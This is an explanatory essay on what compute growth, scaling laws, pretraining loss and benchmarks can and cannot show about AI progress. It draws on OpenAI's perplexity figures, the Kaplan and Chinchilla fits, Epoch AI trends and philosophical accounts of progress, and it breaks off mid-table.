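# What scaling laws and compute trends can establish about AI progress

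## Change, improvement and progress

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) tend to look at curves showing how much computation went into training each new model, how accurately the models predict text, and how they score on tests. Computation and test scores have risen while prediction errors have fallen, and people often cite these trends as proof that AI is progressing. In November 2026 Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI (the company that makes ChatGPT), summarized the case for one of these curves in four lines, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in his newsletter. Barak said that OpenAI can measure a number and "if it's smaller then the model is better", that clever ideas make the number smaller, and that better models are better at having clever ideas. He also said that OpenAI does not think it wise for people to race through this cycle until their models are more capable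 than they can monitor, align (make behave as intended) and control.

"Better" seems to have two meanings here. At the start, a model is better because it predicts text more accurately, which is what the number measures. Two lines later, a model is better because it can help with research, which is a different ability, even if the two tend to go together. The warning at the end only makes sense if people could get more of both and still end up worse off. Mowshowitz says that one cannot argue with the summary, but notes that it does not show that the smaller number caused the jump in mathematical ability that OpenAI reported alongside it. When everything improves over time, it is easy to find correlations between measures even if one did not cause the other.

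### What the curves measure

Barak was summarising OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The number in it measures how well a language model predicts what comes next in a text. The model gives a probability to every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might follow. Wei (2024), then a researcher at OpenAI, gives an example in *Intuitions on language models*: "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to ___". If the next word in the real text is "drink", a model that gave "drink" a probability of 0.6 has done well, and a model that gave it 0.01 has done badly. Wei describes the "goodness" of a model as how close its probability for the actual next word comes to 1.0.

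This is a legitimate but narrow sense of "better", because the model is scored on how well it predicts what somebody wrote. If the writer got a date wrong, a model that predicted the wrong date scores higher than one that predicted the right date.

*Loss* is the average error of these guesses over a long stretch of text, so lower is better. Developers measure it on text that they kept out of the training data, because otherwise a model could score well by memorising the answers. *Log-perplexity* is another name for a language model's loss, counted per token. A model with a perplexity of six is as uncertain about the next token as a person guessing the roll of a fair die. OpenAI gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If those are natural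 logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1. That drop looks small, and nobody could have predicted the mathematical results from it.

Loss is always measured on a particular text that someone has chosen, and here the text was OpenAI's own computer code. Pachocki warns that how well the older GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given their training data.

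*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Wei treats it as the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, which is a reasonable rough rule because a bigger model does more arithmetic for each word it reads. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "compute" more broadly, to include chips, software and data centres. A *scaling law* is an empirical formula that relates the loss to model size, amount of data or training compute. Researchers fit the formula to existing models and then use it to estimate the loss of larger ones. In Wei's paraphrase, anyone who scales up compute should expect a better language model, where "better" again means better at predicting the next word.

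A *benchmark* is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks and an agreed scoring method. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency and one of the main funders of early AI. Researchers at the time made grand claims about general intelligence. Benchmarks gave them concrete problems to compete on instead, and gave funders a basis for allocating money. Benchmarks have since become the main way machine-learning researchers evaluate anything, including whether their field is making progress.

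*Capability* is what a model can do on a class of tasks when somebody prompts and equips it properly. A benchmark score is evidence about a capability, much as an exam mark is evidence about what a pupil knows. According to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a score depends on the model, the version of the test, the prompting, the computing budget for answering, the judge and the date. A larger or smaller budget can change the score even if the model stays the same.

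### One sentence, three claims

"AI is progressing" runs together three claims that people can accept or reject separately. OpenAI's figures will do to illustrate all of them.

Log-perplexity fell from 0.99 to 0.76, a change that anyone with the models and the test text could check.

OpenAI's newer models predict code better than its older ones. Describing the same fall in loss as an improvement requires choosing prediction as the ability to judge and counting lower loss as better.

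Whether the arrival of these models is a change for the better depends on how they affect the world, and no measurement of loss could settle that.

A person who wants companies to stop training larger models can agree about the log-perplexity and the prediction and still deny that things are getting better. Pachocki comes fairly near to this position. He calls the falling log-perplexity progress, but in the same post he proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and commit not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This suggests that he doesn't consider the fall entirely good news.

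In *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, Qiu (2026) writes that image-processing researchers also use "progress" for three different things: a higher score on a fixed dataset, a better method under stated conditions, and a better solution to the problem people actually have with their pictures. A higher score can be evidence of a better method, and a better method can help with the problem, but neither is guaranteed. For example, some benchmarks for software that recovers detail in low-resolution photographs create their low-resolution pictures by digitally shrinking sharp ones. Real cameras lose detail differently, so a program can become excellent at undoing the shrinking, and rise in the benchmark's rankings, without doing much for real photographs. Qiu adds that a method with a slightly lower benchmark score may be the bigger advance if it copes with unfamiliar cameras or shows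 where its output is uncertain.

### Progress and mere change

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Progress* (2002), the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto explains that calling a step from stage A to stage B progress means that B is better than A relative to some standard. "Change" and "development" are neutral words that can also describe something getting worse, such as a growing tumour.

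The definition does not specify a standard, and the same change can be progress by one standard but not by another. Niiniluoto uses the example of a traveller from Helsinki. Distance from Helsinki measures success if the aim is to get as far from home as possible, but if the aim is to reach San Francisco, only the distance still to go matters, and a long journey in the wrong direction is not progress. Curves of compute and loss mostly measure distance from the starting point, showing how far the latest models have come from earlier ones. Even the loss curve does not show how much further the loss could fall, because OpenAI does not know how much of its test data is unpredictable in principle.

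Dellsén (2021), in *Understanding scientific progress*, agrees that "progress" is partly a value word, one that describes and evaluates at once (philosophers call such words "thick"), but cautions that progress is primarily progress *on* something and need not make the world better as a whole. Two centuries ago people blamed infectious diseases on bad air. Science made progress on infectious disease when the germ theory replaced that idea, but other things may have got worse over the same period. Dellsén suggests that overall progress in science is what remains after adding up the gains on some topics and the losses on others. Anyone claiming that AI was progressing overall would have to do the same.

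The word "progress" in its larger, unqualified sense has a history, which may be why it makes whatever it describes sound better. In the eighteenth century the French thinkers Turgot and Condorcet held that scientific discovery and political freedom reinforce each other and improve human life over the long run. Hegel and Marx went further and held that history has a goal. Two world wars and a record of colonial conquest made such confidence look naive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes a much more modest view now emerging among philosophers, that progress is possible but is local, open-ended and not linear. A smooth curve on a chart is too easily read as progress in the older sense.

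It is also easy to mistake evidence of progress for progress itself. Anybody can count publications and citations, and a country whose scientists publish more may well be learning more. But papers contribute very unequal amounts to knowledge, and a high citation count shows only that a paper influenced other scientists, possibly in the wrong direction. To find out whether it advanced knowledge, somebody has to read it and compare what it says with what people knew before. Niiniluoto therefore treats such counts as *indicators*, which help people estimate progress but are not what progress consists in. Philosophers dispute whether it consists in truth, solved problems or something else. Estimates based on indicators can be wrong, so a step may look like progress on the available evidence when it isn't, and progress may occur without anybody knowing.

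Loss and benchmark scores, much like citation counts, are indirect measures of progress for anyone who wants more from AI than accurate predictions and high test scores. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity "does not directly correspond to a task we care about", but he cares about it because he expects new capabilities to appear as it falls. Compute is an even less direct measure. Dellsén distinguishes what constitutes progress from what merely promotes it. For example, a new concept may not be an advance in knowledge by itself but may make one possible later. Training compute looks like a clear case of something that can only promote progress, because using more of it improves nothing on its own.

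### From compute to value

To conclude from a compute curve that things are getting better, one has to show that more compute lowers the loss, that lower loss brings greater ability, that this ability gets useful work done, and that the work is worth having. Each step needs its own evidence. More measurements of compute and loss, for example, would not show an employer what happens in an office.

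The public evidence linking compute to AI ability is patchier than the familiar charts make it look. Scaling laws connect compute to loss, and Costa stresses that compute, model size and data "describe inputs, not capability by themselves". Costa also checked how often compute and ability can be compared directly using public data. Ability was measured by *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (here 50%), as estimated by the independent evaluator METR. Only seven of the 62 AI systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute, so in that sample, separate charts of the two would mostly show different systems.

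A single model's abilities can also improve without its loss falling. Letting a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, called chain-of-thought reasoning, drastically increases its capabilities, but OpenAI notes that it does not reduce the model's perplexity at all.

Doing well on benchmarks is also different from doing a job well. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily checked answers. Work is often messier, since tasks may depend on each other or on people in other departments, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work went well. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The models may still be useful, but the evidence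 for that has to come from people using them.

The link from useful work to value differs from the others because it requires a standard of value as well as measurement. Bengio and colleagues report that people use AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail. This work is useful to the fraudster, and a researcher might well measure a gain in productivity. Almost everybody would refuse to call that gain progress, because they already hold a standard, independent of the measurement, by which fraud is bad. Less extreme cases also require a standard. If a program lets one translator do the work of three, researchers can measure the hours saved, but whether the change is an improvement depends on how one values cheaper translation and weighs it against what one thinks is owed to the other two translators.

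## What compute growth and loss curves establish

Researchers have measured the step from compute to loss more exactly than any other step between compute and value. They have trained hundreds of models of different sizes to do so, and their formulas give the loss to two decimal places. Compute is simpler to describe than loss because it is a resource that developers use.

### Compute as an input

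Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and chips, estimates in its regularly updated *Trends in AI* (2026) that the training compute of frontier language models (roughly, the largest of their day) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. This means compute has doubled every 5.2 months and grown by a factor of about 10,000 in total. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

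Developers have raised compute by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Longer training supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train a model for more than about nine months, and on current trends the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises about 49% a year, much more slowly than compute, so the cost of training has also grown, by about 3.5 times a year. Compute growth therefore depends on how much companies choose to buy, and it would slow if they chose to buy less.

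Outsiders can rarely count the operations in a training run, so they usually estimate them with a rule of thumb, C ≈ 6 × N × D. C is training compute, N is the number of *parameters* (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Training also involves working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter.

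For example, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, compared the rule with a full count for six smaller models and found that the two agreed to within about 10%. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 850 times as many as Chinchilla.

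A count of operations does not measure the resources used to perform them. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calls this count "logical compute", meaning the arithmetic that a model's design implies, regardless of which chips perform it or how much electricity they use. Two companies can therefore report the same training compute and have very different power bills.

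In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that quadrupling infrastructure every year is an amazing feat of logistics, but that most people should count it as a cost. If two models are equally good, the one that took less compute is the greater achievement. A curve of rising compute, taken alone, is consistent with either great success or great waste.

OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks, including coding and search, even though Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for its *pretraining* (the initial, and usually the largest, stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text). Earlier whole-numbered GPT models had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations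 of pretraining to continue that pattern.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to *post-training*, the further training that developers give a model once it can predict text. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train might now cost $20 million to pretrain and the same $2 million to post-train. These figures are rough, and the savings vary with the benchmark.

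The comparison also depends on which compute is counted. Epoch AI counts only the final training run. If the experiments leading up to it are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It's also unclear how to count compute when a developer uses a large model to write training text for a small one, since the large model's compute could reasonably be included in the small one's total.

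*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, released a month earlier, on about a fifth of the training compute. The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year. The compute trend line tracks those largest runs, which don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once it had learned to apply the new methods at scale, so the gap may be temporary.

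### Effective compute

One response is to adjust compute for the quality of the methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho defines *effective compute* as training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the old method's compute, the gain is three, and a run of 10²⁵ operations with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁵.

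That figure of three depends on judging when two models have reached the same level, using a measure of output such as loss or a benchmark score. A rise in effective compute is therefore not separate evidence that models perform better, because the calculation already includes better performance at a given compute.

Estimates of the efficiency gain vary enormously, partly because few developers publish what their models cost to train. Bengio and colleagues cite studies that suggest a gain of about three times a year, with a plausible range of two to six. Ho found published estimates with error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess, which includes post-training, is ten, with an 80% chance of a value between two and 50. Ho also worries that if developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, efficiency will seem to rise faster than it does for the tasks people care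 about. He thinks the effect is modest because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress to estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with two designs, the Transformer, on which today's language models are based, and the LSTM, which it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a lax loss target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so its measured efficiency gain over the LSTM rises as developers train larger models, even if nobody invents anything new. In that case, someone who used an early Transformer as the baseline would measure no gain over the same period.

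Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. These were the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Ho finds this plausible but points out that their experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ operations while their conclusions extend to 10²³, an extrapolation he calls heroic. He suspects that better training data explains much of the gain.

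### Two formulas for loss

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages linked from Reddit. They found that loss followed a *power law* in compute. When a model had enough data and a suitable size, its loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.050, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and some of the paper's lines stayed straight over more than seven orders of magnitude. The model's shape, such as its depth or width, made little difference.

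The paper also advised developers with ten times as much compute to make their models about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers accordingly built very large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. They tested this finding with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

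The earlier error came partly from how training runs were scheduled. Developers gradually shrink the adjustments they make to a model's parameters during training, and the model does best if this schedule ends when the data does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model. Losses measured partway through a long schedule are higher than a properly timed short run would give, which distorted the comparison between larger models and more data. Most of their models were also very small, and neither problem was visible in the straight lines they fitted.

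Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, one that assigns each possible next token its true probability. E is above zero because text is not fully predictable, and no amount of compute can lower it. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

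For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the larger model takes 100 times as much compute. Its loss is about 6% lower, and perplexity falls from about 6.9 to about 6.1. At the growth rates Epoch AI reports, developers need just under three years to increase compute a hundredfold, and training cost rises about 36-fold in that time.

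The same improvement looks larger after subtracting the floor from the loss. Only 0.25 of the original 1.94 was removable, and the larger model removes half of that.

### How the numbers have held up

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this fit. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. The published formula fitted them badly. One reason was that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 matters a great deal when D is in the hundreds of billions. Another was that the program that searched for the best coefficients had stopped too early, as the original researchers confirmed. The published margins of error were so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify them. The new fit is

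L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

| | Published fit (Hoffmann and colleagues) | New fit (Besiroglu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Share of removable loss that the larger model removes | 50% | 56% |

The two fits more or less agree about Chinchilla, which is close to the range of the data, but they disagree substantially about how much further the loss can fall. Chinchilla is 0.25 above the floor on the published fit and 0.16 above it on the new one. The new floor of 1.82 is slightly above the 1.81 that the published formula predicts for the larger model, so if the new fit is right, no model of this kind could reach that loss at any size. But the new floor has a standard error of about 0.03, so the difference between 1.81 and 1.82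 could easily be noise.

The new fit supports the practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla's makers had used 20, but the published coefficients implied about 70 for a model of its size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why the optimal ratio barely changes with scale: it grows as compute to the power (α − β)/(α + β), which is close to zero when the exponents are nearly equal.

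The fitted numbers also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains a fit for C4, another collection of web pages, and its coefficients imply a loss floor of about 1.87. With Gopher's compute budget, the best model would have 73 billion parameters on C4 and 40 billion on DeepMind's own collection. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the text, because the 40 billion comes from the faulty fit and the 73 billion from a different method. When Hoffmann and colleagues used the same method for each collection, they found that model size and data should grow at roughly equal rates on C4 and on computer code too.

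A formula that fits existing runs well may still predict new ones badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the formula to all of the same DeepMind runs, and it matched even the largest. When they fitted it only to the smaller runs and predicted runs with 50 times as much compute, the predictions were noticeably worse, and they worsened further as the difference in compute grew. Their own formula, which also includes the number of examples a model processes between adjustments, predicted losses more accurately at up to 1,000 times the compute. But they tested it only on runs of up to about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

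Developers have meanwhile stopped following the 20-to-1 rule because they also consider the cost of running a model once it is trained. The rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a company that expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model for far longer, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. This takes more training compute than necessary to reach the same loss, so the choice reflects a different goal rather than an error in the rule.

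### The scaling paradox

Ord starts from the exponent of 0.050 in the Kaplan formula. Halving the loss therefore requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, which is about a million. On the original chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute increases a millionfold. The improvement looks rapid because the axes are logarithmic and the scales were chosen so that the line runs from corner to corner.

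Scaling laws describe severely diminishing returns, yet people cite them to explain why AI has improved so quickly. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was visibly better than the last, but in most areas of life people would expect that from 70 times the resources, and would suspect that something was wrong with a method that kept needing such increases. Ord explains this apparent paradox by arguing that AI has improved impressively over time but unimpressively for the resources used. Companies could afford to keep increasing compute because their initial budgets were so small.

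The arithmetic is right, but "a million times" depends heavily on the choice of formula. The Kaplan formula has no floor, so enough compute can always halve the loss. The Hoffmann formula has a floor of 1.69, and half of Chinchilla's loss would be 0.97, which no amount of compute could reach. Halving only the part above the floor takes roughly a hundredfold increase in compute on the published coefficients and about a fiftyfold increase on the corrected ones. Those are still large increases, but a developer who thinks the removable part is what matters faces a much less discouraging figure than one who looks at the total loss.

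Kaplan and colleagues gave a reason for preferring the removable part of the loss. If a string of random characters were added to every passage in the test, no model could predict them, so every model's loss would rise by the same amount. An improvement would then be a smaller percentage of the total loss, even though the models were exactly as good as before. Real text also contains unpredictable material, so a small percentage fall in loss may represent a large gain in what a model can do with the rest of the text.

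Equal reductions in loss need not be equally useful. Loss is an average over tokens, and some tokens matter more than others. Suppose a solution to a physics problem runs to 1,000 tokens and only the last one gives the answer. If a model's probability for the correct answer goes from 0.01 to 0.9, its loss on that token falls by 4.5, but its average loss over the whole solution falls by only 0.0045. A model could achieve the same average improvement by getting slightly better at predicting commas, and the loss curve would look the same.

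Ord accepts a version of this reply. He says the benefits of AI, including financial returns, may grow much faster with compute than the technical measures do, and that a company could rationally keep buying ever more expensive improvements if the later ones were valuable enough. Scaling is therefore not necessarily a bad bargain, but this faster growth in benefits is only a possibility.

Better algorithms may sometimes improve the rate of diminishing returns to compute, contrary to one part of Ord's argument. He writes that they only lower the compute needed by a constant factor. Gundlach and colleagues found this to be true of the post-2017 changes to the Transformer that they tested, but the Transformer itself seems to have had a steeper curve than the LSTM. If so, another change of design could improve the returns again. Ord himself thinks such a discovery is possible, since people learn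 to reason without reading the entire internet.

### Why lower loss is better

There is a sound mathematical reason for judging predictions by their loss. If a model gives the token that comes next a probability q, its loss on that token is −ln q, which is small when q is near 1 and very large when q is near 0. Suppose that the real next word in Wei's sentence about Dartmouth students is "drink" 60% of the time. A model that gives "drink" a probability of 0.6, and lumps all the other words together, has an expected loss of

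−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67.

If the model gives "drink" 0.9, its expected loss is 0.98, because the loss is high in the 40% of cases where the students like something else. If it gives 0.5, its expected loss is 0.69. Overconfidence and excessive caution both raise the expected loss, which is lowest at 0.6.

In general, a model's expected loss is lowest when it gives every possible token its true probability. Let p(y) be the true probability of token y and q(y) the model's. The model's expected loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by the sum of p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)] over all tokens. Because ln x is never greater than x − 1, this sum is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p are the same. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, E is the expected loss of a predictor whose probabilities are all correct, so no model's expected loss can be lower.

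A lower loss, measured on enough fresh text, is a real improvement in prediction, like a more accurate weather forecast. But the model is estimating the probabilities of what people write next in a particular body of text, including their mistakes.

The choice of text can also change which model predicts better. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, a model more than twice its size, on a varied collection of texts. Chinchilla predicted most of them better, including books and medical papers, but Jurassic-1 was better on mathematics problems and on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system. Which model is the better predictor overall depends on how much weight each kind of text is given.

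There is evidence that improvements usually carry over to other text. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as on web pages, and found that loss on the books and Wikipedia fell roughly in step with loss on the web pages. But these tests still measured only how well the models predicted text. Kaplan and colleagues said it would be important to find out whether lower loss also led to better performance on relevant language tasks, which can't be determined from the mathematics of the logarithm used to calculate loss.

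### What kind of law it is

Bengio and colleagues describe scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". The general relationship has held across a millionfold range of model sizes, a good record that explains why investors take it seriously. But researchers infer it from past training runs, and it may fail with more compute or data than those runs used. It also predicts technical measures, not value to users. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved as expected from the scaling laws.

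Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Physicists can derive the gas law from how molecules move, so they know when it should fail, for example when a gas is very dense. Kaplan and colleagues hoped for a similar theory of scaling. Several mathematical models now produce power laws under simplified assumptions, but according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why the loss of real language models follows one. Without an accepted explanation, it is hard to predict where the power law will stop holding.

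Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their own scaling laws would break down. If developers followed their advice and increased data only slowly, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss predicted for that amount of data, so at least one of their formulas had to fail. They put the crossing point at about 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. Chinchilla came close to it two years later, and by Epoch AI's estimate Grok 4 used hundreds of times as much. The prediction assumed that developers would keep following the paper's advice, but they passed the crossing point partly by using far more data than it had recommended.

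The coefficients of every scaling law are specific to a model design, body of text and training method, and even the way a model divides text into tokens affects them. Lu suggests reading the formulas as laws about ratios, which relate a change in compute to a change in loss but don't guarantee any level of ability at a given amount of compute. The formulas also don't include dates, so a forecast for 2030 requires an assumption about how much compute companies will buy by then, which depends on money, chips and electricity.

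The fit is imperfect even within the observed range. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their curve of lowest loss against compute bends slightly on logarithmic axes, so lines drawn through the smallest, middle and largest runs give different predictions at higher compute. They left the bend out of their analysis. The floor, E, may be the least certain number, since nobody has trained a model that reached it. Researchers estimate it by extending the curve to an infinitely large model with infinite data. The two fits to DeepMind's runs show that a modest change in the curve can move E by half the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the floor.

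## From lower loss to greater ability

A model with a lower loss predicts text better, but people mainly want models that can write programs, answer questions and solve problems. They often take falling loss as a sign that models are improving at those tasks too. OpenAI's record of November 2026 is the best public test of that idea, and it supports the idea much better over some periods than others.

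### OpenAI's record

Pachocki matches log-perplexity values to abilities. GPT-3.5, at 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning. OpenAI saw much stronger abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once log-perplexity fell below 0.8, and the breakthrough on open mathematical problems came at 0.76. OpenAI had been giving its models such problems for more than a year, so earlier models had also tried them.

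*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

Scaling laws alone suggest that loss should fall by less each year. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, steady growth in compute removes a constant share of the remaining removable loss each year. A sudden steepening of the decline would require a jump in compute, better methods or both.

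In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this view, the company fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but considers it the leading explanation. Pachocki's explanation is similar. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If gw is right, the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research.

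The older line also fits the years it covers only roughly. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely changed until 2026, except for GPT-4.5. The recent fall is therefore "seven times faster" than an average that includes both the earlier drop and the long plateau.

### Why better prediction could bring ability

Pachocki calls a language model a compressor, which amounts to calling it a predictor, since a program can use the model's predictions to store text in less space. The program gives shorter codes to tokens with higher predicted probability. The ideal code for a token has −log₂ q bits, where q is its predicted probability. If OpenAI's loss figures use natural logarithms, storing the company's code would take about 1.43 bits per token with GPT-3.5 and about 1.10 with the model whose loss is 0.76.

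To compress text it hasn't seen, a model has to learn regularities that hold beyond its training data. Some are simple, such as a closing bracket following an opening one, but others are harder to learn. If a program calls a function and a comment on the next line gives the result, a model can reliably predict the comment only by working out what the function does. As loss falls, the model has already learned the easy regularities, so further improvement has to come from the harder ones. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and argued that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that produced it.

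*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) calls this the compression hypothesis and points to a gap in it. Statistical learning theory links good prediction on new data to finding a simple model of the data, in a technical sense of "simple", though some philosophers dispute even this link. Researchers then assume that the simple model must resemble a simulation of the world. But a model may predict code well partly because it has learned the habits of a particular group of programmers, which would help little with anything else.

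The historical record is better evidence than the theory. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Later models reached successively lower losses and gained new abilities without anyone having to design a separate system for each one. Pachocki also points out that loss has stayed useful for longer than most benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, and giving GPT-2 most modern ones would make little sense. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise says that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

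Still, almost everything changed at once in this history. The newer models had more compute, different data and better post-training, and they often did more reasoning before answering. This makes it hard to answer Mowshowitz's doubt about causation with a dozen or so models from one company.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same data, with the same tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) and the same design. Models with the same loss did about equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. So loss can be a very good guide to ability when everything else about the training stays the same, but in practice developers frequently change other parts of the training too.

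### Ability without lower loss

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, though users would probably say the models improved noticeably in that time. According to Lee, METR's time horizon was four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and three hours for GPT-5. For GPT-5.2 it was about six hours, roughly 90 times as long as for GPT-4. These estimates are very noisy, but the rise is too large for any plausible error to account for all of it.

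Jared Kaplan, the first-named author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, responded to Pachocki in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he also compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026):

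| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
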